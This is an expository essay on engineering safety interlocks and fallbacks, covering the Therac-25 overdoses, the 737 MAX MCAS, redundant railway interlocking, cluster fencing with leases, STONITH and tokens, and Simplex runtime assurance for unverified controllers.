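| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Survived with minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died of the overdose five months later |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Up to 25,000 in AECL's reconstruction | Died of the overdose three weeks later |
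| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of complications from the overdose |

After the Hamilton accident, AECL could not reproduce the fault but suspected a turntable microswitch. It changed the switch logic and claimed this made the machine at least five orders of magnitude safer. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic wanted a separate sensor on the turntable, independent of the computer. The Canadian regulator asked for one that November, but AECL did not fit it.

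The Yakima machine already had the new switch logic when it injured its first patient. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed the accelerator could have malfunctioned, given the claimed improvement.

### An edit made within eight seconds

The two Tyler accidents came from a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of several simultaneous tasks finishes first. In March 1986 an experienced operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed that the prescription was for electrons, and corrected it. The software handled this as follows:

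1. When she reached the bottom of the screen, the keyboard task marked data entry as complete.
2. The data-entry task read "x", set the beam for X-rays, and began adjusting the steering magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. She moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e", and returned to the bottom before the magnets were ready. The software checked for edits only at the start of the delay, so the data-entry task missed the change.
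4. Another task did read the new value and moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. The data-entry task found entry still marked complete and let the treatment continue.

The beam was now set for X-rays and the turntable for electrons, but the software apparently did not compare the two, and the screen showed "beam ready". When the operator started the treatment, the machine gave the patient an overdose and stopped with the message "Malfunction 54". It displayed a dose far below the prescription because the radiation had saturated the detectors. The operator could not see or hear the patient, since the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. She pressed "P" to proceed, as operators normally did after a pause, and the machine gave him a second overdose as he was getting up to find help.

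AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault, and the hospital put the machine back into service. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient. She and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked out that the fault depended on typing speed. He needed practice before he could edit quickly enough to trigger it reliably.

AECL told hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape its switch open. This was a physical interlock of a sort, but it blocked a keystroke and did not act on the beam.

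### A counter that returned to zero

The 1987 overdose had a different cause. While staff set up a treatment, the software repeatedly ran a test routine that added one to a variable called Class3 each time. If Class3 was not zero, the software checked the turntable's position. Class3 was stored in one byte, which can hold only the numbers 0 to 255, so on every 256th run it returned to zero and the software skipped the check.

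The operator at Yakima had left the turntable in the field-light position. He gave the "set" command just as Class3 was zero, and the software fired the full beam with no target in place. AECL corrected this by setting Class3 to a fixed value instead of adding one to it each time.

AECL had been correcting the Tyler fault for nine months by then. One of its managers said the other changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the Yakima overdose, but nobody had yet installed them.

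### Blown fuses in Chicago

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiotherapy centre in Chicago, looked for the same fault in the centre's Therac-20. Whenever a new class of students began using the machine, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and then the problem disappeared for months. Borger found that certain unusual editing sequences blew the fuses by triggering the same error that had caused the Tyler deaths. The Therac-20's protective circuits had prevented the beam from turning on.

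Each blown fuse was therefore a warning about the software, but it looked like a minor electrical fault. The number of injuries on the Therac-20 measured how safe the program and the circuits were together. Suppose a program makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 treatments, and independent hardware misses one such error in 1,000. The machine then harms a patient once in 10 million treatments, so a hospital could use it for decades without an injury. If the manufacturer keeps the program and removes the hardware, the rate rises to one in 10,000.

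Leveson (2017) makes the same point in *The Therac-25*, writing that software is not safe or unsafe by itself. It is less clear that the Therac-20's good record reassured AECL, since the company's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 used Therac-20 routines. The company had other reasons for confidence. Its 1983 safety analysis assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it excluded any that remained. It also put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justification.

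The final corrections, which regulators approved in 1987, included the turntable sensor and a hardware circuit that stopped the beam after one excessive pulse. The earlier software had waited for three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration said software corrections alone were not enough because, even if they fixed the known errors, he was not convinced that there were no others.

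### The control column and the 737 MAX

The 737's horizontal stabiliser is a small wing at the tail. An electric motor tilts it to keep the aircraft balanced, or trimmed. The pilot uses the control column to move the elevators on the stabiliser's trailing edge. In a runaway, the motor keeps tilting the stabiliser when it should not. If this pushes the nose down, the pilot's natural reaction is to pull the column back.

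On earlier Boeing models, pulling back on the control column also stopped runaway trim, because switches at the column cut off electric trim that opposed the pilot. The pilot did not have to work out what had failed. *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), an article on the specialist blog Satcom Guru, traces Boeing's reliance on this cutout back to the 707.

The 737 MAX's larger, repositioned engines changed how it handled. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s. When the wing met the air at a high angle (the angle of attack), MCAS tilted the stabiliser nose-down so that the column would feel heavier to pull.

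A pilot at a high angle of attack is usually pulling the column back, so the old cutout would have stopped MCAS just when it was meant to act. Satcom Guru's *Connecting Dots from Command to Action* (2019) explains that Boeing therefore included an override. According to the *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual*, pulling the column back still interrupted other electric trim, but not nose-down commands from MCAS.

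MCAS took its angle of attack from a single sensor. If that sensor read too high, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight. Pilots could reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on the column, but releasing the switches reset MCAS, which acted again five seconds later. This cycle could repeat indefinitely, according to the FAA's review of the Boeing 737 MAX (copy published by the Senate Commerce Committee). To stop it, the crew had to use two other switches that disconnected the trim motor.

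On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. A false angle-of-attack reading had set off MCAS on both flights.

### What the investigators concluded

The Indonesian investigation found nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). AirInsight reproduces its findings that relying on one sensor left MCAS open to a single failure, and that Boeing should not have relied on crews to carry out a memorised procedure. Boeing had assumed that crews would deal with a malfunction within three seconds, although the crews did not know that MCAS existed (Los Angeles Times, 2019, *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*).

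The same aircraft had malfunctioned in the same way on its previous flight. That crew eventually used the cutout switches, trimmed by hand and reached their destination. The captain did not report using the switches, which the investigators considered a critical omission, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). The maintenance engineer did not realise how serious the fault was, and the aircraft flew again the next morning. As with the first breaker failure at Salem, the manual action worked but the fault remained.

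The FAA also asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review how it had certified the aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that nobody had assessed MCAS as a complete function. MCAS did not compare sensors, and its authority over the stabiliser had no limit suited to the danger. Boeing had gone against its own instructions by treating pilot action as the main protection before trying to remove the hazard from the design.

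Boeing's reasoning depended on a short calculation. It allowed one second for a pilot to recognise a fault and three more to react, and MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second:

0.27 × (1 + 3) = 1.08 degrees

Boeing judged that a pilot could easily overcome that much. The reviewers found no studies to support the four seconds and cited research in which pilots took far longer. The calculation also covered only one activation. Boeing considered repeated activations no worse than one because it assumed the crew would fully retrim the aircraft after each.

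The crew was not an independent backup either. The false angle-of-attack reading that made their intervention necessary also set off other warnings, which the reviewers thought could distract them from noticing the trim.

The cutout switches stopped the trim motor but left the stabiliser where it was, and the crew could then move it only with a hand wheel. The wheel became harder to turn as speed and mistrim increased. Pilots therefore needed to restore the trim electrically before using the switches, but nothing on the aircraft enforced that order.

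Boeing's remedy was mainly a software change. MCAS now compares two sensors and switches itself off for the rest of the flight if they differ too much. Boeing's *737 MAX Software Updates* states that MCAS acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and can never move the stabiliser by more than the pilot can counteract with the control column.

### Guards that workers defeat

People can defeat even a physical interlock. A 2006 study of metalworking machinery, published by the German statutory accident insurers, estimated that workers had bypassed about 37% of protective devices, permanently or temporarily. It linked about a quarter of accidents on such machines to the practice. These figures are rough because they came from questionnaires, but they are too high to blame on a few reckless workers. Workers had a reason to bypass a guard if it slowed production or got in the way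 during setup.

Software safeguards can also be disabled or overridden. Uber disabled the factory-fitted emergency braking on its test cars while they were driving themselves. The Therac-25 let staff dismiss most faults without bypassing anything, by pressing "P", up to five times in a row. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. One operator testified that she had become insensitive to the messages, few of which concerned patient safety.

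After the Hamilton accident, the Canadian regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate faults end the treatment. The company instead cut the number of retries from five to three. In her 2017 article, Leveson gives the general rule that it should be easy to put a machine into a safe state and hard to put it into a dangerous one.

### Hardware or independence

There is a good case for software interlocks because they can easily apply complicated conditions, whereas a lever frame needs another piece of metal for each one. The old column switches could not apply the rule MCAS needed, which was that trim should stop when the pilot pulls back unless the angle of attack really is high.

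Software can also test the equipment around it, and the 737 MAX has a software version of the column cutout in case the physical switches have failed unnoticed. Software voting among sensors prevents some needless stops, which gives workers less reason to bypass the safeguard. Software also does not wear as the latches at Salem did.

Leveson and Turner accept that programmers can build protection against software errors into software. They object to giving one program sole responsibility for safety, because a single error can then kill. On this view, a safeguard's value depends on its independence from the thing it guards against, so a relay that takes its signal from the faulty computer is no better than another software check.

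The Therac-25 accidents mostly support them. A second computer with its own turntable sensor and its own means of stopping the beam could have caught the mismatch at Tyler. It could also have caught the wrong turntable position at Yakima, because it would not have depended on Class3. But someone would have had to show that the second program was sound, and separate programmers can make the same mistake, as the Shuttle's did through their test data. A circuit that stops the beam after one excessive pulse is much easier to check. Leveson notes that engineers could test electromechanical systems almost exhaustively, which is rarely possible with software.

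On the 737 MAX, the column switches were physical and did not depend on the angle-of-attack sensor, but they gave no protection against MCAS once Boeing had let it override them. Software that compared the sensor with a second one would have been a better safeguard, so here too independence mattered more than whether the safeguard was physical.

The choice between software and hardware still had some influence, because software is easy to change. Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed turns. During flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds by adding values to a table in the software, and the joint review found no documented safety analysis of the software after that change. A hardware change would have required someone to design, build and fit a new part, though it might also have escaped analysis.

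## Computers that cut each other off before taking over, 1970s to 2026

A second computer could have caught the Therac-25's errors, but when two computers can each take control, something has to choose between them. The simplest such device is an arbiter. *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter* describes it as a box with two buttons and two output lines that show which button someone pressed first. Nobody can build one that is certain to answer within a fixed time, however good its parts are.

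### Stuck between 0 and 1

An arbiter usually stores its result in a flip-flop, a circuit with two stable states that stand for 0 and 1. Between them is a balance point, like the top of a ridge between two valleys. If two requests arrive almost together, they can leave the circuit near that point, in a state engineers call metastable, and it may stay there for a while before settling into one of the stable states.

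The computer scientist Leslie Lamport recalls on a Microsoft web page that designers understood the problem in the 1950s, forgot it, and rediscovered it in the early 1970s. *Anomalous Behavior of Synchronizer and Arbiter Circuits* (Chaney and Molnar, 1973) reports that the problem was causing computers from several manufacturers to fail at significant rates, because some of their parts did not share a clock.

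Chaney and Molnar photographed oscilloscope traces of flip-flops whose two inputs changed together. In one type, the output hovered between the voltages for 0 and 1. In another, the two outputs, which should always be opposite, rose and fell together several times before settling. No waiting time was long enough to guarantee that a flip-flop had settled. They also knew of no commercial flip-flop whose specification let a designer predict how often it would fail this way.

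Lamport (1984) argues in *Buridan's Principle* that the limit does not depend on the circuit. He uses an old puzzle about a donkey between two bales of hay. The bales are at positions 0 and 1, and A(x) is the donkey's position after some fixed time if it starts at x. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so A(0) = 0 and A(1) = 1. If A varies continuously, it must take every value in between as x goes from 0 to 1. So for any fixed time, even one long enough for the donkey to starve, some starting points leave it between the bales. For an arbiter, the starting point is the time difference between the two requests, and the bales are the two possible answers.

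A rule for close calls, such as "if in doubt, choose 0", does not solve the problem, because the circuit then has to decide whether it is in doubt, which is another decision of the same kind. Random electrical noise does not help either, because it is as likely to push the circuit onto the balance point as off it. The argument assumes that physical systems behave continuously. Lamport believes that quantum mechanics does not remove the problem, but says he has no general argument for this.

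When requests arrive that close together, either answer is usually acceptable. The harm comes from having no answer when the next part of the machine needs one, because one circuit may read an in-between voltage as 0 and another as 1.

### How long to wait

In practice, designers give the circuit extra time to settle. Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, works out how much this helps.

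Near the balance point, the voltage difference between the two sides of the flip-flop grows by a factor of e (about 2.72) in each interval τ. To stay undecided for one more interval, the circuit must have started e times closer to balance, which is about e times less likely. The chance that a metastable circuit is still undecided after time S is therefore e^(−S/τ).

Suppose the incoming signal changes F_D times a second and the machine samples it F_C times a second. If a change falls within a short window T_W around a sampling moment, the flip-flop may become metastable. This happens T_W × F_C × F_D times a second, so the mean time between failures is

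MTBF = e^(S/τ) / (T_W × F_C × F_D)

In one of Ginosar's examples, a chip runs at low voltage and high temperature, with a τ of 100 picoseconds and a T_W of 200 picoseconds. Its clock runs at 1 GHz and the signal changes 1,000 times a second, so the flip-flop becomes metastable 200 times a second. A clock cycle lasts 10τ, so each extra cycle of waiting multiplies the time between failures by e^10, or about 22,000.

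| Time allowed | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|
| 1 cycle | 110 seconds |
| 2 cycles | 28 days |
| 3 cycles | 1,700 years |
| 4 cycles | 37 million years |

Waiting three cycles may be enough for one chip, but a million such chips would together still produce a failure about every 15 hours. Shortening the wait makes failures much more frequent. In an example from the University of Washington's *Metastability*, doubling a clock from 10 to 20 MHz cuts the time between failures from 25 million years to 1.33 seconds.

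Waiting does not help if two circuits sample the same signal separately, because they can settle on different values. Ginosar describes a spacecraft, which he calls J, that ran for a year of tests without a fault and then burned out its power supply shortly before launch. Two circuits had sampled one signal, and one had settled on 1 and the other on 0, which turned on too many units at once. Similarly, if two computers sample a handover signal separately, each may get a valid but different value, and both could then take control, or neither. It is safer for one circuit to sample the signal and pass the result to both computers.

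### Three processors and a vote

British Rail's Solid State Interlocking (SSI) uses three computers in place of the relays that had earlier replaced mechanical locking in signal boxes. Rail Engineer's *Forty years of Solid State Interlocking* (2025) dates its first use to 1984, at Dingwall in Scotland. SSI first controlled conventional signals at Leamington Spa in September 1985. British Rail developed it with the manufacturers GEC General Signal and Westinghouse, partly because relays were expensive and filled large rooms. About 600 SSIs were still in service in 2025.

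*Safety Assurance in Interlocking Design* (Morley, 1996) describes the three processors as identical. They run the same program, and each compares the outputs of all three. If two outvote the third, the system disconnects it and continues with the other two for as long as they agree. Before a replacement processor can take part, the two working ones must give it an up-to-date record of the railway.

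The Australian Rail Track Corporation's maintenance standard *Solid State Interlocking (SSI)* (2005) states that losing one processor has no effect on the signalling, but losing two or three turns every signal red. After staff install new processors, the interlocking waits four minutes before it can resume normal working, and someone has to enable it from the technician's terminal.

Rail Engineer reports that SSI equipment averages about 10 years between failures, compared with a calculated 2.5 years. If the 10-year average applies to each processor, failures are independent, and staff take four hours to replace a processor, a second processor will fail during a repair about once in 36,000 years at any one interlocking, or once in 60 years across all 600.

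The vote does not protect against an error in the program that all three processors share. The core program is only about 20 kilobytes, which made it easier to check thoroughly, though Morley notes that a full mathematical proof of the machine code was impractical.

Shook (1986) explains in *Microprocessors in Fail Safe Systems* that European suppliers cross-checked redundant processors, much as they had cross-checked relays. North American suppliers preferred to build the safety checks into a single processor. A single processor needs less hardware, but there is no second one to outvote it if it is faulty.

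### How two processors cut off a third

A vote gives little protection if the outvoted processor can keep sending commands, so something outside that processor has to block them. Morley's description of SSI's architecture does not specify the switch that does this. *Multi-processor module* (Cooper and Piatt, 1995), a patent application for a faster SSI processor, describes software that compares the triplicated hardware, but it does not describe the disconnection either.

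A Westinghouse patent does describe one. Brown, Corrie and Wilson (1985), in *Computer-based interlocking system*, set out a related design rather than SSI itself, although Brown and Corrie also worked on SSI. It has three computers, A, B and C, and if A goes wrong it works as follows:

1. Each computer receives all three outputs and compares them in pairs.
2. A differs from B and from C, while B and C match. A is the only computer in both of the mismatched pairs.
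3. Each computer has a separate error line for reporting each of the three, and B and C both report A.
4. A logic gate combines the reports. When at least two computers agree that A is faulty, the gate can switch off A's power supply.

A single faulty computer cannot cut off a healthy one, because the gate needs reports from two computers. A computer without power cannot send a command, whatever its program contains. The software still has to identify the faulty computer, and the gate and power switch have to work.

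Detecting the fault takes up to a second, and a wrong command could do harm in that time. The output circuits therefore act on a command only if it appears in two successive cycles, which gives the other computers time to cut A off first.

Once A is off, B and C cannot outvote each other, so if they disagree for more than two cycles, they shut the whole system down. Brown and colleagues warn that staff would then have to run the railway by emergency procedures, which may be less safe than normal working.

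### Permission that has to keep changing

Voting on commands also fails to catch a fault in the circuits that carry them out. An electronic output can stick on as well as off. If a steady voltage means "clear", a stuck output can't be told apart from a real clear signal. Norton and Brown (1980) point out in *Railway control signal dynamic output interlocking systems* that such a fault stays hidden until the signal next has to change. On a commuter line, a fault that begins late in the evening might go unnoticed until morning.

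Their solution, also from Westinghouse, was to require the computer to keep switching its output between 0 and 1 to give permission. A steady 0 holds the equipment in its safe state. A circuit called a diode pump converts the switching into the current that holds a relay closed. Each time the voltage rises, a capacitor passes a little charge to the relay's supply, and each time the voltage falls, the capacitor resets. A steady voltage, high or low, passes no charge, so the supply drains and the relay opens.

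A computer that freezes therefore loses control without anyone having to detect the freeze. But the alternation shows only that the program is still running. A program can keep the relay closed even if it has the points in the wrong position or is stuck in a loop that includes the switching instruction.

Brown and colleagues' design adds a check on the output itself. The processor in control inserts test pulses too short for the signalling equipment to respond to. Two other processors check for these pulses at the output and compare the output with the command they received. Each must hold a relay closed for power to reach that group of outputs, so either can cut the power by letting its relay open.

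SSI's trackside modules also depend on regular contact with the interlocking, which sends each one a message at least once a second. A module that detects too long a gap puts its equipment into a safe state. Morley notes that this can happen by mistake if the interlocking is only running slowly. This mistake is acceptable on a railway because it results in a red signal.

### Dead or slow

A company usually runs a website or database on a cluster, a group of computers that work together, so that the service can keep running when one computer is slow. In a simple cluster, a primary computer accepts changes to the data while a standby keeps a copy. The primary sends regular messages called heartbeats, and the standby takes over if they stop.

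The heartbeats may have stopped because the primary is dead or overloaded, its operating system has paused the program, or the network between the two computers has failed. All of these look the same to the standby. If the standby takes over while the primary is still working, both will accept changes and their copies of the data will diverge. Engineers call this a split brain.

A longer wait makes a split brain less likely, but it does not give the same assurance as it does with a metastable circuit, where a designer can use the known time constant τ to calculate how quickly the risk falls. No similar constant exists for how long a network may stay down or a program may stay paused.

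Late messages can also cause problems between interlockings that are each working properly. Morley analysed how neighbouring SSIs set a route across their boundary, allowing for messages that arrive late, twice or not at all. He found moderately serious flaws in the design and proved that a simple change would remove them.

### Leases

A lease is permission to act that expires after a fixed time. A lock service grants it to one computer at a time, and the holder has to keep renewing it. If the holder stops renewing, the service waits for the lease to expire and then grants a new one to another computer. The service does not have to contact the old holder first, so the method still works when the network connection to that holder has failed.

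The lock service usually runs on several computers and acts only when a majority agree. Any two majorities of five computers share at least one member, so two candidates cannot both win if each computer votes for only one.

The holder and the lock service have to measure time consistently. If the holder's clock runs 1% slow, it shows 9.9 seconds when 10 have passed, so the holder has to stop using a 10-second lease by the time its own clock shows 9.9 seconds. The holder should also count from when it asked for the lease, not from when the reply arrived.

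Even with perfect clocks, a lease works only if the old holder stops in time. Suppose machines A and B share a storage device:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The lock service grants A a 10-second lease |
| 8 seconds | A confirms that its lease is valid and prepares to write to the storage device |
| 8.1 seconds | A's operating system pauses the program |
| 10 seconds | The lease expires |
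| 12 seconds | The lock service grants B a lease |
| 13 seconds | B writes new data |
| 20 seconds | A's program resumes and sends the write it had prepared, which overwrites B's data |

A's lease was valid when A checked it. A second check just before the write would shorten the gap but not eliminate it, because the pause could fall between that check and the write. The write could also leave A before the lease expired and then be delayed in the network.

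### Cutting the power

Fencing deals with this by cutting off the suspect computer's power or its access to shared data before its replacement takes over. Cutting the power is called STONITH, short for "shoot the other node in the head". The standby signals a remotely controlled power switch to turn the primary off and waits for confirmation before taking over. In the timeline above, A would have lost power before B started and could not have sent its old write.

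In reactor-trip terms, this is usually an energise-to-trip design, because the standby has to deliver a command, often over the same network whose failure triggered the alarm.

GitHub, which hosts software code, kept its files on pairs of servers, one active and one on standby. It used STONITH, which lets one server power off the other, to keep both from being active together. GitHub's *Downtime last Saturday* (2012) describes an outage in which this safeguard failed. On 22 December 2012, engineers were investigating a fault in a pair of network switches after an update. They stopped a program on one switch to collect data from it.

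The other switch then had to detect whether its partner had failed. If the links between them went down for 2 seconds, it would treat its partner as dead and take over smoothly. If the links stayed up but it received nothing from its partner for 5 seconds, it would treat its partner as faulty and start working alone, which was far more disruptive. The engineers had stopped the program that could reset the links, so the links stayed up. The switch started working alone, and most of the internal network froze for about 90 seconds.

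Many standby servers stopped receiving heartbeats and sent commands to cut their partners' power, but the frozen network failed to deliver some of the commands. When the network recovered, both servers in a number of pairs were set to be active, and they shut each other down.

Keeping both servers in a pair off prevented further data corruption but left the pair unable to serve users. Before restarting each pair, staff had to work out which server had been active, because that one had the latest data. Where the central logs were inconclusive, they had to start one server without its file service and read its own records. The site was down for more than five hours. GitHub decided to switch off automatic failover before any future network change. It also acknowledged that its servers' dependence on the shared network for these messages had been a known problem for some time.

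Like the two remaining processors in Brown and colleagues' interlocking, two servers cannot outvote each other. A third computer can break the tie. Another common remedy is to make one server wait several seconds before it sends the command to cut the other's power. If the power switch acts faster than that, the other server stays on.

With a watchdog timer, the standby can take over without sending the primary a command. Each computer has a hardware timer that restarts it unless its program keeps resetting the timer. A primary that freezes or loses its lease stops resetting its timer, and the standby waits until that timer must have run out. As with alternating outputs, a primary that stops signalling loses control, even if the network is down.

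### Numbered tokens

Another approach leaves the old primary running and has the storage device reject its writes. Each time the lock service grants a lease, it issues a fencing token, a number one higher than the last. The holder attaches its token to every write. The storage device records the highest token it has received and rejects any write with a lower one.

In the timeline, suppose A's token is 7 and B's is 8. B's write at 13 seconds raises the storage device's record to 8. When A's write arrives at 20 seconds with token 7, the device rejects it, regardless of how long A was paused or what A's clock shows.

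Until B's first write, the device still has token 7 on record. If A resumes at 12.5 seconds, the device therefore accepts A's write even though the lease has expired. If B has already read the old data by then, B's next write may overwrite A's change. B can prevent this by registering token 8 with the storage device before it reads anything.

The measures differ in what they guarantee:

| Measure | What it guarantees | What it leaves to software |
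|---|---|---|
| Lease | The lock service recognises one holder at a time | Making the old holder stop when its time runs out |
| Power cut | A computer without power sends nothing more | Choosing the right computer, delivering the command and confirming that it worked |
| Watchdog timer | A computer restarts if its program stops resetting the timer | Resetting the timer only while the computer should be in control |
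| Fencing token | The storage device rejects writes with a number lower than its record | Issuing the numbers in order and checking them at every write |

A token is the least physical of these measures, because the storage device checks it in software. The advantage is that this check runs at the final element, on a different machine from the suspect one. But a token protects only devices that check it. The old primary can still send emails, give users out-of-date answers or operate a machine that doesn't check tokens. Cutting the old primary's power stops all of these at once, except for messages already in transit.

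Where the check happened mattered in the Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025, which disrupted many websites and apps. According to Amazon, the fault began in the system that maintains the internet addresses of its DynamoDB database in Virginia. One program produced successive plans for the address records, and three redundant programs, called Enactors, applied them. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one in force.

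One Enactor passed this check and then ran into unusual delays. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The first Enactor then overwrote the new plan with its old one, much as machine A did in the timeline. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, which removed every address for the database in that region. The automatic system could not repair the empty record, so engineers restored it by hand.

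The plans came in a known order, so the system could have compared them at the moment of each write, as a storage device does with fencing tokens. That check would have stopped the delayed Enactor from replacing the new plan with the old one.

The outage also showed a drawback of leases. Amazon manages the physical servers behind its rented computers through leases, and the system that renewed those leases depended on DynamoDB, so many expired during the outage. Computers that customers were already renting kept running, but Amazon could not start new ones on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, so many leases needed renewing that they timed out again before the system could finish. Engineers had to limit the incoming work and restart parts of the system before it could catch up.

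## Verified fallback for unverified controllers, 1998 to 2026

Fencing deals with a computer that has gone silent or that other computers have reported as faulty. A controller can also give bad commands while running normally, and its designers may be unable to rule this out beforehand if it is a neural network or a large new program. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs such a controller with a simple, verified one and a switch that chooses between them. The switch only has to check that the simple controller could still bring the machine back to safety, not whether the complex controller is faulty.

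Simplex was first used to upgrade control software while a plant was running. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) demonstrated this in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, on a system that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing. Simplex now belongs to a wider family of methods called runtime assurance, which monitor a controller in operation and override it when a safety limit is near.

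Sha later argued for spending effort on a simple fallback instead of on several complex versions of the same program. Foo explains in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, slides on Sha's 2001 paper of the same name, that splitting a fixed amount of effort among diverse versions can raise or lower reliability, depending on the architecture. For example, suppose a program of complexity C, built with effort E, has a probability e^(−C/E) of completing a mission without failing, and a team has 10 units of effort for a job of complexity 1.

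| Use of the budget | Chance that the critical function survives |
|---|---|
| One version | 90.5% |
| Three versions with a third of the effort each, and a two-out-of-three vote | 83.3% |
| A complex version with 5 units, and a fallback of complexity 0.1 with 5 units | At least 98.0% |

Even if the three versions fail independently, the vote does worse than one version because each of the three now has only a 74.1% chance of success. The last row assumes that the switch works and acts in time. In that row, the complex version has only an 81.9% chance of completing the mission, so the machine will spend more time on a fallback that performs less well. In a dissertation for a committee that Sha chaired, Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

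### States the fallback can recover from

The state of a machine is the set of quantities that determine what it does next, such as a car's position and speed. The recoverable set contains every state from which the simple controller can bring the machine to a steady, safe condition without breaking a safety limit on the way. The switch runs the following test at each control step:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
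2. The switch predicts the state that this command would produce by the next step.
3. If that state is in the recoverable set, the command goes through.
4. If it is not, the simple controller takes over immediately.

Suppose the machine starts inside the set. A command that passes the test keeps it inside until the next step. If a command fails the test, the simple controller takes over while the machine is still inside. Every state the machine passes through on the way back is also recoverable, because the simple controller is already recovering from it. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the machine never leaves the set.

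This proof holds however the complex controller behaves, even if it is badly trained or under an attacker's control. It requires accurate measurements, a prediction that allows for its own errors, working actuators and a simple controller that behaves as its designers proved it would.

Designers often find a recoverable set with a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that the simple controller always reduces. A common choice is V = xᵀPx, where x is a list of errors, such as an angle and a speed, and P is a table of weights. The states with V below a chosen value form an ellipsoid. Because the controller reduces V, a system that starts inside the ellipsoid stays there, so designers choose a value that keeps the whole ellipsoid within the safety limits.

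### A car approaching a stopped lorry

A car is travelling at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, towards a stopped lorry. The simple controller does nothing but brake, at 6 m/s², so it needs

20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 m

to stop. If the handover takes 0.2 seconds and the car does not accelerate meanwhile, it travels another 4 m. The state is therefore recoverable only if the lorry is at least 37.3 m away. At 30 m/s the distance would be 81 m.

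If the complex controller is accelerating the car at 3 m/s² during the handover, the car covers 4.06 m and reaches 20.6 m/s. It then needs another 35.4 m to stop, for a total of 39.4 m. The designers have to allow for the worst command the complex controller could give in those 0.2 seconds, or make the switch block that controller's commands at once.

The switch also needs the prediction in step 2. Suppose it runs its test every 0.1 seconds and the lorry is 39 m away. The car still has 1.7 m to spare, but at a steady speed it will travel 2 m before the next test, so the handover has to start now. A switch that tested only the current state would wait for the next test and start the handover 0.3 m too late.

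### Why switching can be unstable

Switching back and forth can do harm even if both controllers are stable. Suppose a machine has two errors, p and q, which turn into each other as it oscillates. Either controller alone would reduce the errors by 47% in each full cycle of 6.3 seconds, but they do it differently:

- Under controller A, an error of 1 in q becomes an error of 1.71 in p after a quarter of a cycle, then shrinks to 0.73 in q after another quarter.
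- Under controller B, an error of 1 in p becomes an error of 1.71 in q, then shrinks to 0.73 in p.

If A is in control whenever the error is in q, and B whenever it is in p, the machine goes through only the quarters in which the error grows. The error increases by 71% in each quarter and is more than eight times as large after a full cycle.

Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that switching among stable linear systems is itself stable if it is slow enough on average. Each controller has its own Lyapunov function, and the condition depends on three quantities:

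- λ is the rate at which each function falls while its controller is in charge. After t seconds, the function is at most e^(−λt) times its starting value.
- μ is the largest factor by which the value can jump at a switch, because the new controller's function weights the same errors differently.
- τ is the average time between switches, called the average dwell time.

Each switch multiplies the value by at most μ, and the time until the next switch multiplies it by e^(−λτ) on average. The value shrinks in the long run if μe^(−λτ) is less than 1, which means

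τ > ln μ / λ

In the example, μ is 4 and λ is 0.2 per second, so the average time between switches must exceed 1.386 / 0.2 = 6.9 seconds. The harmful pattern switched every 1.6 seconds. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so some faster patterns would also be harmless. It limits only the average, so it permits an occasional burst of quick switches.

This result is only partly useful for Simplex because it requires every controller to be stable, and nobody has shown that for an unverified one. The recoverable set still keeps the machine within safe limits, but the machine can oscillate inside them.

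A minimum time between switches can also be dangerous if it applies in both directions. Hespanha and Morse warn that some nonlinear systems can diverge before that time has passed. The simple controller must be able to take over at any moment, so a delay should apply only to handing control back.

### Returning control to the complex controller

On the F-8, only the pilot could return control to the computers. A machine without a pilot usually needs an automatic rule, and the simplest is to make the condition for returning to a controller stricter than the condition for staying with it.

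In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) applied such a rule to a pendulum that a motor balances upright. A small neural network normally controls the motor. The simple controller takes over when V reaches 1 and hands back control when V falls below 0.1. Because V varies with the square of the error, the error must shrink to about a third of its size when V was 1 before the network regains control. Nesti and colleagues chose 0.1 by experiment.

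They also built a small rover with a rule closer to the F-8's. If the rover gets too close to an obstacle, the simple controller stops it, and a person has to acknowledge the stop before the neural network can drive again.

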